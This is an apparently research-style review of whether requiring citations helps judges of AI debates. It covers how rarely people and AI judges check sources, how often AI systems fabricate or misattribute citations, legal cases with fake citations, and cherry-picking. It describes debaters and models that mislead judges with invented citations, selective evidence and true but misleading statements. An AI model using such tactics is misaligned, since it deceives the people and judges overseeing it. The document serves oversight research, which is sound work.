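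The 2024 study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested early versions of Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat. Its 21 participants, who had doctorates or were studying for them, asked questions in their own fields and thought aloud while a researcher watched. They were encouraged to click on links, and opened about one source per question with the AI systems and 3.8 with Google. Google's users have to open pages to get an answer, so the difference is due more to how search engines work than to trust. But the participants opened few of the AI systems' sources even though they were experts under observation, and all 21 noticed cases in which a source didn't support the claim.

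| Study | Readers | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people asking their own questions | Moving the cursor over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging accuracy | Moving the cursor over a reference | About 22% with ChatGPT, under 25% on all nine systems |
| Ouyang and Narechania | The same students | Clicking on a reference | About 12% with ChatGPT, less on the others |
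| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 21 experts | Clicking on a source | 0.8 to 1.3 sources per question, out of 3.6 to 5.0 on display |

People say they are more careful than this. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of AI systems, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, while 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. Reviewing the AI system's own sources was among the most common methods. The survey and the experiments don't necessarily conflict, since a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check sometimes. Also, about 39% of respondents said they checked when the subject was important, whereas most of the questions in the experiments had no consequences for the participants.

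Readers can also check sensibly while opening few citations. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in Ouyang and Narechania's tests, so a student who clicked on 12% of them would have opened about one per answer. If that reference supports the claim the rest of the answer depends on, the student has checked well. None of these researchers reports whether readers chose the most important citations.

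Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did find that disagreement made people check more. In the second half of each session, participants asked questions that either fitted their existing opinion or went against it, such as why zoos should or should not exist. They opened an average of 0.48 sources when the question fitted their opinion and 1.72 when it didn't.

This could help in a debate, because one side always argues against whatever the judge believes. But a judge who starts out believing the wrong answer could check the honest debater's sources closely and accept the other debater's without checking. In Carro and colleagues' debates, about half of the human judges started out believing the wrong answer.

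### What AI judges do with invented references

An AI judge can't check a source unless someone gives it the text or a search tool. Without either, it has to go by how the citation looks. The evidence on how much this sways AI judges is mixed. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, the 2024 study that gathered web pages on both sides of yes-or-no questions, found that a page's relevance to the question influenced models most, and that scientific references had little effect. This suggests that a debater could not persuade an AI judge just by filling an argument with references.

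More recent judges have done badly on a harder test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model added invented citations, institution names and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers, and the right answers were left plain. Three AI judges then chose between the two. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78.8% of the time, and the weakest, Gemma 4 26B, did little better than chance.

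Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same pairs before the rewriting, so the citations may not have caused all of these errors. For a rough comparison, another of their tests used questions from the same collection, but with wrong answers that sounded confident and right ones that sounded hesitant. All three judges were right more than 92% of the time (last column of the table). Evidently they could recognize most of the right answers, and a confident tone rarely misled them. Invented citations and jargon misled them much more often.

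| Judge | Invented citations | The same, with a warning | The same, after self-review | Confident tone instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

The middle columns show two attempts to correct this bias. In one, the researchers warned the judge in advance that authoritative-sounding citations could sway its decision. In the other, the judge reviewed its own decision for signs of the bias and then decided again. The warning worked better for all three judges. For Claude, it corrected 62 of 106 errors, while self-review corrected 28. When Claude reviewed its errors, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that its decision had been unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question, and so left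 the win with the debater who had used the fake citation.

Differences between the tests could explain why these results differ from those of the 2024 study. The earlier models read whole web pages, where references are a small part of the text, while the newer judges compared short answers in which the citation was much more prominent. The newer test also combined citations with jargon and institutional names, any of which could have influenced the judges. Both tests used models that are no longer the best available. Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than the two other judges, so stronger models may be better at resisting invented citations, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

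Hou and colleagues gave four smaller AI judges the same pairs of scientific answers that the experts had compared. The judges couldn't open the sources. They favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources. On the larger dataset, this preference was stronger than the experts', at 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points compared with 1.8 for the experts. Unlike the experts, the judges didn't clearly penalise answers whose citations failed to match the reference list.

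The researchers then altered the reference lists but not the answers. When they scrambled the titles or changed the years, the judges' preference for the answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they shuffled the web addresses so that each title had the wrong link, it fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and for two of the four judges the drop could have been due to chance. A reader who tried the links would consider this a serious fault, but an AI judge without web access can't try them. The judges also reacted more to wrong past dates than to future dates, which are obvious errors. This is hard to explain if they were looking for signs that a source was fake. They seem to respond to how a reference looks, but not with consistent approval or suspicion.

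### What the false side gains

A simple model shows how the third premise follows from the other two. Suppose that a citation raises the judge's trust in a claim by an amount *p* just by being there, and that the judge checks it with probability *c*. If the judge checks a good citation, trust rises by a further *g*. If the judge checks a bad one, trust falls by *d*. On average:

gain from a good citation = *p* + *cg*

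gain from a bad citation = *p* − *cd*

advantage of the good citation = *c*(*g* + *d*)

Both debaters benefit from *p*, the effect of merely having a citation, so it cancels out. The honest debater's whole advantage comes from checking. If the judge never checks, *c* is zero and a bad citation persuades the judge as much as a good one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the presence of a citation adds 4 points of trust, that a good citation gains 2 more when the judge checks it, and that a bad one loses 10. If the judge checks one citation in ten, a good citation gains 4.2 points on average and a bad one gains 3.0. The false side gains slightly less per citation than the true side, but does much better than it would by citing nothing. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the risk of a check would deter debaters from using bad citations.

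The premise also assumes that both debaters cite equally. As the opposite case argues, a debater with the wrong answer may have trouble finding a real page that supports it, but a debater willing to invent a source doesn't need one. The honest debater may have no source to cite, since some true claims don't appear on any page. If that debater admits this and the other makes up a source, only the false side benefits from *p*. Yin and colleagues tested AI judges in this kind of contest, with citations only on the wrong side. A citation rule that nobody enforces could therefore be worse than no rule, because it leads the judge to expect citations and puts the debater who won't fake them at a disadvantage.

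For the same reason, the experiments with chatbots don't show that citations would hurt the true side in an ordinary debate. If both debaters cite and the judge checks neither, each side's chances of winning stay about the same, whatever the quality of the citations. The judge would gain nothing from the rule except perhaps more confidence in the verdict, which is harmful when the verdict is wrong.

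### Whether debate judges would behave differently

The main objection to this case is that almost all the people in these experiments were using a chatbot or a search engine. They did not have to give a verdict, nobody contested the answer, and they usually lost nothing by being wrong. A debate judge must give a verdict and hears from an opponent whose job is to point out faults.

Being asked to judge probably makes people somewhat more careful about citations. The experts in Hou and colleagues' data compared two answers, though they didn't have to pick a winner, and they tended to mark down faulty reference lists and didn't reward long ones. But Ouyang and Narechania's students were evaluating accuracy and still clicked on few references. Neither group had much at stake. Michael and colleagues did score their judges on accuracy, but they also penalized them for every extra round, and a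 judge on the open web would face a similar trade-off between time and certainty.

An opponent makes more difference. A chatbot user with nine references doesn't know which to doubt, but an opponent in a debate can name the bad one and say what is wrong with it, so the judge has to open only one page. The inventors of debate relied on this same narrowing of a dispute. An opponent's objection may also work on an AI judge as Yin and colleagues' warning did, which substantially cut the errors of all three judges.

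Another finding by Warren and colleagues supports the objection. After participants had rated the chatbot, the researchers told them whether its answer was right. Trust rose or fell sharply, and it no longer mattered whether the answer had come with source icons. Solid evidence of an error can therefore remove whatever trust a citation adds by being there. But the participants learned of the error from researchers who had no reason to mislead them, whereas a judge hears about it from a debater who wants to win and would make the same accusation against a good source if it might work. Unless the judge opens the page, they have only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

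Judges in AI debates often have no chance to check citations. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges in one part of their experiment to rely only on their prior belief and the arguments in the debate. Rahman and colleagues told their AI debaters that the judging criteria included "effective use of reference sources with proper citations", which gives a debater a reason to cite a source even if no one checks it.

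*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructed AI judges to assess whether evidence was specific and verifiable, and to consider the credibility of cited sources. These criteria are sensible, but the judges had only the text of the debate. An invented statistic attributed to a named institution is specific and sounds verifiable, so a judge who follows such instructions without access to sources may reward it.

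No published experiment appears to report how often debate judges open the sources that debaters cite, though that data would easily settle the objection. In the best-known human debates, judges could not open the source because the experimenters hid the story from them. The rates for chatbot users are the best available substitute, but they may underestimate how often a judge would check sources with help from an opposing debater.

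They could also be too high. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports something close to the missing figure for AI judges, although the tasks didn't involve citations. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge, and reviewed how often the judges had verified the answer for themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairings where debate improved the verdicts, judges verified at least 78% of the time, with or without an opponent present.

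In the other two pairings, judges seemed to rely on the opponent instead of checking sources themselves. When gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B, it verified 82% of the time in consultancy but 31% in debate. A small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Both judges' accuracy stayed about the same, so the opponent's criticism was roughly as useful to them as the checking it replaced. That may not hold if the opponent is defending the wrong answer with a bad source. A judge who hears two debaters argue over a citation may feel that someone has already examined it, and so have less reason to open the page than a chatbot user reading alone.

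## Do the cited sources exist and say what is claimed?

Citations that nobody opens do little harm if nearly all of them are real and support the claim. Researchers often count fabricated citations (no such source) and misattributed ones (a real source that says something else) together as "hallucinations". But the two errors have different causes, and access to search prevents fabrication much better than misattribution. Warren and colleagues found that people verify AI answers selectively, so many errors of either kind would probably go uncaught before a debate's verdict.

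### How the errors arise

A language model without search writes a reference as it writes anything else, by producing words that plausibly come next. Its training data contained many references, so it can combine a likely author, title, journal and year into a reference to an article that doesn't exist. It cites famous papers correctly more often because their details appear many times in the data. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier research in which 90% of the valid references that models produced were to the most-cited tenth of papers.

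With search, the model has real pages to cite. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common arrangement, in which software divides the sources into short passages and gives the model the ones that seem relevant. The model then writes an answer with citations. But a claim may come from the model's memory, from a page other than the one cited, or from a careless reading of the cited page. For example, *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations*, an audit of advice on knee injuries, reports that Google's Gemini cited a surgical paper's hypothesis as if it were a finding.

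Claims can also become less faithful to their sources as AI agents pass them along. "Deep research" systems, which write long reports with citations, often divide the work among several agents. One agent searches and summarises, another takes notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from what the others pass on. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions, sampling up to 200 sentences from each agent. They counted it as a mistake when an agent wrote something its inputs did not support, relied on uncited material, or lost the citations.

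Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes least often, in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the documents found by a search made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the agent that took notes made them in 70.8%. The orchestrator introduced most of the errors (84.7%) in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. A reader who followed one of those mistaken citations might find nothing relevant, even though the system had read a page that supported the claim.

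Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations then rose by about five percentage points.

### How often the source does not exist

Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten search-connected systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. If an address led to an error or no reply, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as fabricated if the archive had none.

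By this definition, the share of fabricated addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The total share that failed, including stale addresses, ranged from 5.4% to 18.5% across the systems.

The fabrication rates that Rao and colleagues report could be too high or too low, although they describe them as lower bounds. The rates could be too high because the archive is incomplete and may lack a page that really existed, or because a model may give the wrong address for a real article, which a reader could still find by its title. They could be too low because some websites display an ordinary page for any address, and the test would count a made-up address on such a site as working.

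The mix of stale and fabricated addresses suggests how a system produces them. None of the dead addresses from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models did not copy them from search results. About 65% of the dead addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, as one would expect if it retrieves pages through a slightly outdated index.

Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Google's agent accounts for the difference. OpenAI's fabricated only 3.5%, so longer research does not necessarily lead to more fabrication.

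Systems can remove most dead links before a reader sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program for testing web addresses and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses the program confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of obstacles such as paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. In an early trial, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged.

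Newer models had few dead links even without such a program. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least 94% of the links from each of those 11 worked, and one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed.

Audits of medical references search for the cited article instead of testing a link. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, published in July 2026, two reviewers searched for every article that five AI systems cited on surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect, and classed an article as fabricated if they could not find it. OpenEvidence, a medical search service, fabricated none of its 47 citations, while ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33 and DeepSeek 13 of 39.

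Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations either, but 34 of them mentioned guidelines without enough detail to identify a document. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did this too. If we leave these out, ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 12 citations and DeepSeek 13 of 19. A citation rule that accepted "according to clinical guidelines" would let a debater avoid any check that the source exists.

### How a program tests support

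To test support for thousands of citations, researchers use AI models, usually in four steps:

1. A program splits the text into separate claims, often one per sentence, and matches each with its citations.
2. It downloads the cited pages.
3. An AI model compares the claim with the page, or with the most relevant passages, and decides whether the text entails the claim. In other words, if the text is true, must the claim be true as well?
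4. The program records whether the citation passed.

Each step can introduce errors. A sentence may contain two claims, only one of which is on the page, and a download may miss part of the text. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation could fail on a sentence it was never meant to support. They also counted a citation as failing if the AI model was uncertain.

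Hirsch and colleagues compared their program with human raters on 50 sentences. Two people labelled each sentence, choosing among six labels such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", and a third settled disagreements. The program gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

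Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.62 between the program and the final human labels, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. It was 0.71 between the two people, so the program agreed with the human labels somewhat less than the two people agreed with each other, although 50 sentences give only a rough estimate.

In an earlier test, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), doctors reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that a checking program had flagged as unsupported. They agreed with the program on 105 of them. This is good evidence that the program raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many bad citations the program missed, because the doctors reviewed only flagged statements. Among the other tools that Rao and colleagues review, one was 84% accurate at classifying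 whether sources support claims. Another, which tests whether references exist, was 97% accurate on artificial examples and 90% on real ones.

Even a fairly accurate program can distort the measured rate. If *u* is the true share of unsupported citations, *m* the share of those that the program misses and *a* the share of good citations that it wrongly fails, then:

measured failure rate = *u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*a*

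Suppose that 10% of citations are unsupported, and that the program misjudges 10% of supported citations and 10% of unsupported ones. It will fail 18% of all citations, and half of those will be supported. In a debate, these errors would discredit good evidence.

### How often a real source fails to support the claim

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Nearly all the links worked, and for the 11 models from the three large companies, more than 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim less often, ranging across those 11 models from 38.9% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

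These rates are probably too high because of how the program handled uncertainty and uncited sentences. The researchers adjusted the program after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong. Still, Seo and colleagues, using a different method, found that 30.6% of citations distorted the source, which is within the same range.

Cited sources supported the models' claims less often when the models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (such as searches) from 2 to 150, the pass rate for support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models had more material than they could combine accurately. Longer research may also lead to more detailed claims, which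 are harder for any one page to support.

The largest study of news answers, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), counted errors per answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attribution. The 31% includes both answers that named no source and answers that misreported one. It also combines invented sources with inaccurate attribution, which the study's companion toolkit lists separately. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other assistants.

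Ouyang and Narechania collected 1,517 references from nine chatbots in July 2025 and scored their accuracy from 1 to 4. ChatGPT had the highest average, 3.25, and Qwen the lowest, 2.27. References that did not exist or would not open scored 1, so the averages do not separate fabrication from other faults.

Qwen may have fabricated some of its references. It had the second-highest score for the authority of its sources, which the researchers judged from whatever details the reference gave, even if the source did not exist. A chatbot that invented references to respectable institutions would score this way, but so might one that cited real institutions badly.

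Some medical audits count invented sources and misreported sources separately. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, published in August 2026, GPT drafted updates to cancer guidelines. It invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from real studies 15 times. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* combines the two errors, reporting that a third of GPT-5's references on an exam for orthopaedic surgeons were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened even when the answer was correct and the reasoning sound. Gemini did better in the knee-injury audit, where 23 of its 25 citations supported the claim.

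| Study | What counted as an error | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | | | |
| Rao and colleagues | Dead web address with no archived copy | 10 systems, 296 to 11,309 addresses each | 3–13% of addresses |
| *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* | Article that reviewers could not find | 17 to 47 citations from each of 5 systems | 0–33% of citations |
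| **Misattribution** | | | |
| Onweller and colleagues | Page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain | 11 models from large companies, 130 questions | 23–61% of citations |
| Seo and colleagues | Citation distorts the source | 761,495 citations from 10 systems | 30.6% of citations |
| *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* | Article does not properly support the claim | 25 citations from Gemini | 8% of citations |
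| **Both combined** | | | |
| EBU | Missing, misleading or incorrect attribution | 4 assistants, 14 languages | 31% of answers |
| *Accuracy Is Not Enough* | Fabricated or misrepresented reference | GPT-5 on a surgical exam | About 33% of references |

### What search changes

Search should help a model much more with citing pages that exist than with citing pages that support its claims. The model only has to copy an address from its search results to cite a real page, but supporting a claim also requires it to understand the page and stick to its content.

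The measurements fit this expectation. Rao and colleagues cite a test of 13 models and 375,000 citations, in which the models fabricated between 14% and 95% of citations. In nearly all such tests, models wrote references from memory, whereas the search-connected systems that Rao and colleagues tested fabricated 3% to 13% of addresses. Misattribution has not become similarly rare. Rao and colleagues also cite a 2023 audit in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences from AI search engines, and the pass rates that Onweller and colleagues later reported range from below that figure to above it. These studies used different models, questions and definitions, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the exact size of the effect.

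Legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinate less often than general-purpose models, but they still make errors. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work in which general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of legal questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal tools with retrieval. These studies count more than invented cases as hallucinations, so the remaining errors need not be fabrications.

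Search can even increase the number of misattributed citations, because only a real source can be misattributed. Suppose a model without search writes 100 citations, of which 40 are fabricated and 30% of the other 60, or 18, don't support the claim. If search cuts the fabrications to 5 but the model reads no more carefully, 30% of the other 95, or about 28, will be misattributed. Bad citations fall from 58 to about 33, but most of the remaining ones cite real sources, so checking that the source exists won't catch them.

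### What court filings show

Litigation resembles a debate with a citation rule. Each side must cite authorities for its legal arguments, and both the other side and the judge have a reason to look them up. In the best-known case of fabricated citations, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the leading database of court decisions about such filings. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate tracker for the United Kingdom reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases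 in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

The database has no column for who caught the error, but some entries include this information. A bankruptcy court in Georgia could not locate a case that a debtor had cited. In India, a company director's lawyer told the Supreme Court that most of the judgments a tribunal had relied on could not be verified. Other entries show that the person deciding a case can miss invented authorities. A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on sources that did not exist. In a Georgia case, where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI, the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order.

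Most recorded cases involve fabrication. Of the 50 latest entries in early May 2026, 42 were for fabricated material, 15 for misrepresented sources and 12 for false quotations, with some listing more than one. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in AI search systems. How people find the errors may explain much of the difference. Anyone can discover an invented case with a free lookup tool, such as the one Hicks describes, which searches more than 18 million citations. But someone has to read a real case carefully to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Even then, a court may blame ordinary bad lawyering rather than AI.

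The total cannot be turned into an error rate, because it depends on several unknown quantities:

recorded cases = filings with AI errors × share caught × share discussed in a decision × share found by the database

Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many filings were written with AI. Charlotin says the database covers only cases in which a court addressed the problem, not all fake citations. It also relies partly on referrals, and its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

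The same problem affects trends. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. More careful lawyers, or judges who no longer bother to write about such cases, would also lower the count.

Late additions may also affect the quarterly figures. If those figures use decision dates, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December. More than 200 older cases would then have been added during 2026, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

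Measuring the true rate requires checking filings whether or not anyone has complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yian Yin, 2026) did this for science by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone did not exist, and found that journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. Nobody appears to have audited court filings in this way. Still, the recorded cases show that some people file invented citations despite the risk of being exposed by an opponent and fined. Many of them did not know the citations were false, however, and a threat works poorly on someone who sees no need to check.

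### What a false answer might add

The systems in these audits mostly chose their own answers. A debater assigned the wrong answer may have fewer real sources to support it, and so more reason to invent a source or overstate the support a real one gives. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology audit from July 2026, shows that a tool can invent citations when good sources run short. None of the tools fabricated a citation when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh on the list. Nine were on a new and broad topic where the researchers had requested 22 articles.

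A debater with the wrong answer might also search for longer before finding anything usable, and Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that cited sources support claims less well after more searching. But a debater who finds real pages that favour the wrong answer can argue for it without citing a nonexistent source or misreporting a real one.

AI search engines tend to agree with the side a question implies. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the three they tested in 2024 gave one-sided answers to between 50% and 80% of charged debate questions. But this measures balance, and it does not show whether citations for the wrong side were less accurate.

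No published experiment appears to have compared how often the true and false sides of an open-domain debate fabricate or misattribute citations. Researchers could do so by having the same model argue both sides of each question and checking its citations without knowing which side was right. The difference between the two rates matters more to a judge than either rate alone. By Bayes' rule, a bad citation changes the odds that a debater is on the false side by this factor:

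share of bad citations on the false side / share of bad citations on the true side

Suppose the false side misattributes 40% of its citations and the true side 30%. If a judge starts with even odds, checks one citation at random and finds it misattributed, the chance that the debater who cited it is wrong should rise only to 57%. If the false side fabricates 8% of its citations and the true side 2%, finding a fabricated citation in the same way should raise the chance to 80%. With these invented numbers, fabrication is rarer than misattribution but is stronger evidence that a debater is wrong. Fabrication is also easier for a debater to avoid, since a program can test every link before the debater submits the argument.

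## Can accurate quotations still mislead the judge?

A debater who tests every link and copies every quotation exactly can still mislead the judge by cherry-picking or by quoting a poor source. Menick and colleagues warned about cherry-picking in the GopherCite paper.

### Twenty studies and six citations

Suppose 20 equally good studies have addressed a question, and 16 favour the right answer while four favour the wrong one. Each debater may cite three studies and picks three that support their own answer, so the judge sees three studies on each side.

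The judge would see the same thing if the studies had split 10 to 10, or 17 to 3 the other way. The judge learns only that each side has at least three studies, so a judge who began with even odds has no reason to favor either side. If six studies were drawn at random instead, a majority would support the right answer 94% of the time, and they would split evenly 6% of the time. Most of the damage therefore comes from letting the debaters choose which studies to cite rather than from the limit of six.

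Other rules would show the judge more of the real balance:

| Rule | Studies shown for the right answer | Studies shown for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each debater cites any three | 3 | 3 |
| Each debater cites up to ten | 10 | 4 |
| Both debaters report everything they found, or argue from a shared list of all 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Each debater receives ten studies at random and shows any of those ten | 8 on average | 2 on average |

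Reporting every study works because the debater with the wrong answer runs out of studies to cite. The judge doesn't need to read all 20, because a list of titles is enough to count them and a program can check that each study exists. But a rule that rewards citing more studies also encourages debaters to pad their lists with weak or repetitive ones.

A shared list of sources avoids some of this if it comes from a neutral search done before the debaters learn which side they are on. The list's quality still depends on the search, and it may contain both good and bad sources, like the pool of factual and misleading sources in the COVID-19 debates.

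*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses a version of the rule in the last row. In its example, each observation is a 9 with probability 1/5 and a 4 with probability 4/5, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the audience to believe the number is high, and the other wants them to believe it is low. If the audience sees equal numbers of nines and fours, the average comes out at 6.5. Cao and Sun instead tie each place in the display to a particular observation. An advocate who withholds an observation leaves its place empty and can't fill it with a more favourable one. When there are many observations, one advocate's nines fill about a fifth of the places and the other's fours fill about four fifths, so the average returns to 5.

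With the 20 studies, this rule leaves the right answer exactly six studies ahead, whatever the random draw. But it requires a fixed list of studies, which the open web doesn't have. Cao and Sun also assume an audience that averages what it sees without allowing for selection. Real people probably allow for it somewhat, but Cao and Sun cite experiments suggesting that they do so too little, including *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026).

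The simplest remedy is to have the judge ask each debater how many studies they found on each side. Without another check, though, debaters have an incentive to lie. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows that evidence is less informative when the audience can't verify how much the sender saw or left out. The sender does best, roughly, by exaggerating and then showing evidence that fits the exaggeration. Debate partly guards against this because the opponent can answer a false claim that "the studies are evenly split" with a list of 16 titles.

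### Misleading with true statements

Counting studies treats each one as a separate item, but true statements can also mislead through what they leave out or imply together. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how persuasive an AI system remains when it has to stick to accurate claims. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against the theory.

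Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points when the model was free to invent evidence, but by only 4.6 points when the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.0 points with it. Since nearly all the theories were false, the instruction gave the true side an advantage it had not had before.

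Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, although a fact-checking program rated 5.9% of its claims false, down from 22.8%. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

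AI models can be persuaded in the same way. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of truthful posts that together suggested an unsupported rumour. For example, if one post places a police officer at the start of an attack and a later one reports the officer's death, a reader may conclude that the officer was the first to die, which neither post establishes. A judge who checked each post for accuracy would find no error. Most of the models accepted most of the rumours. The acceptance rate stayed above half when five copies of a model voted, or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the posts.

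Neither experiment included an opponent, who could have supplied the missing context or pointed out that the posts contain nothing about the order of deaths.

### When an opponent can supply what was left out

Economists have long studied whether competition between interested parties brings out the truth. In their classic 1986 paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts considered parties who can withhold evidence but not falsify it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one of the results, everything relevant comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A debate meets this condition whenever one debater defends the right answer. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) similarly finds that adding an opposing party never leaves the decision-maker worse off if disclosure costs nothing and a party can prove the truth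 outright.

In the example of the 20 studies, a review that counts all 20 could provide that proof. If one has been published, the debater with the right answer can cite it, and the other debater's three studies become much less persuasive. An opponent can also easily correct cherry-picking when the missing evidence is on the same page, as in the story debates.

But Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A debate judge knows less than the debaters by design. The economists' assumption that disclosure is free and conclusive is also often false.

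Accurate quotations can still mislead the judge partly because space is limited. If no published review covers the studies, the debater with the right answer can cite three of them and say that 13 more agree, and the opponent can reply that the 13 are flawed. Either claim fits in a sentence, but checking it would take pages. If arguments also have a word limit, a debater who explains why a quotation misleads has fewer words left to argue their own case.

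When each debater cites three studies, the quality of those studies can still help show who is right, but only to a judge who can tell strong evidence from weak. If the studies differ in quality, the best three of 16 should be better than the best three of four. For instance, if quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to the result, the debater with the right answer can choose three of the 16 that average about 88, while the other debater's best three of four average about 60. An expert might notice the difference, but a judge who treats all published studies as equal would see a tie.

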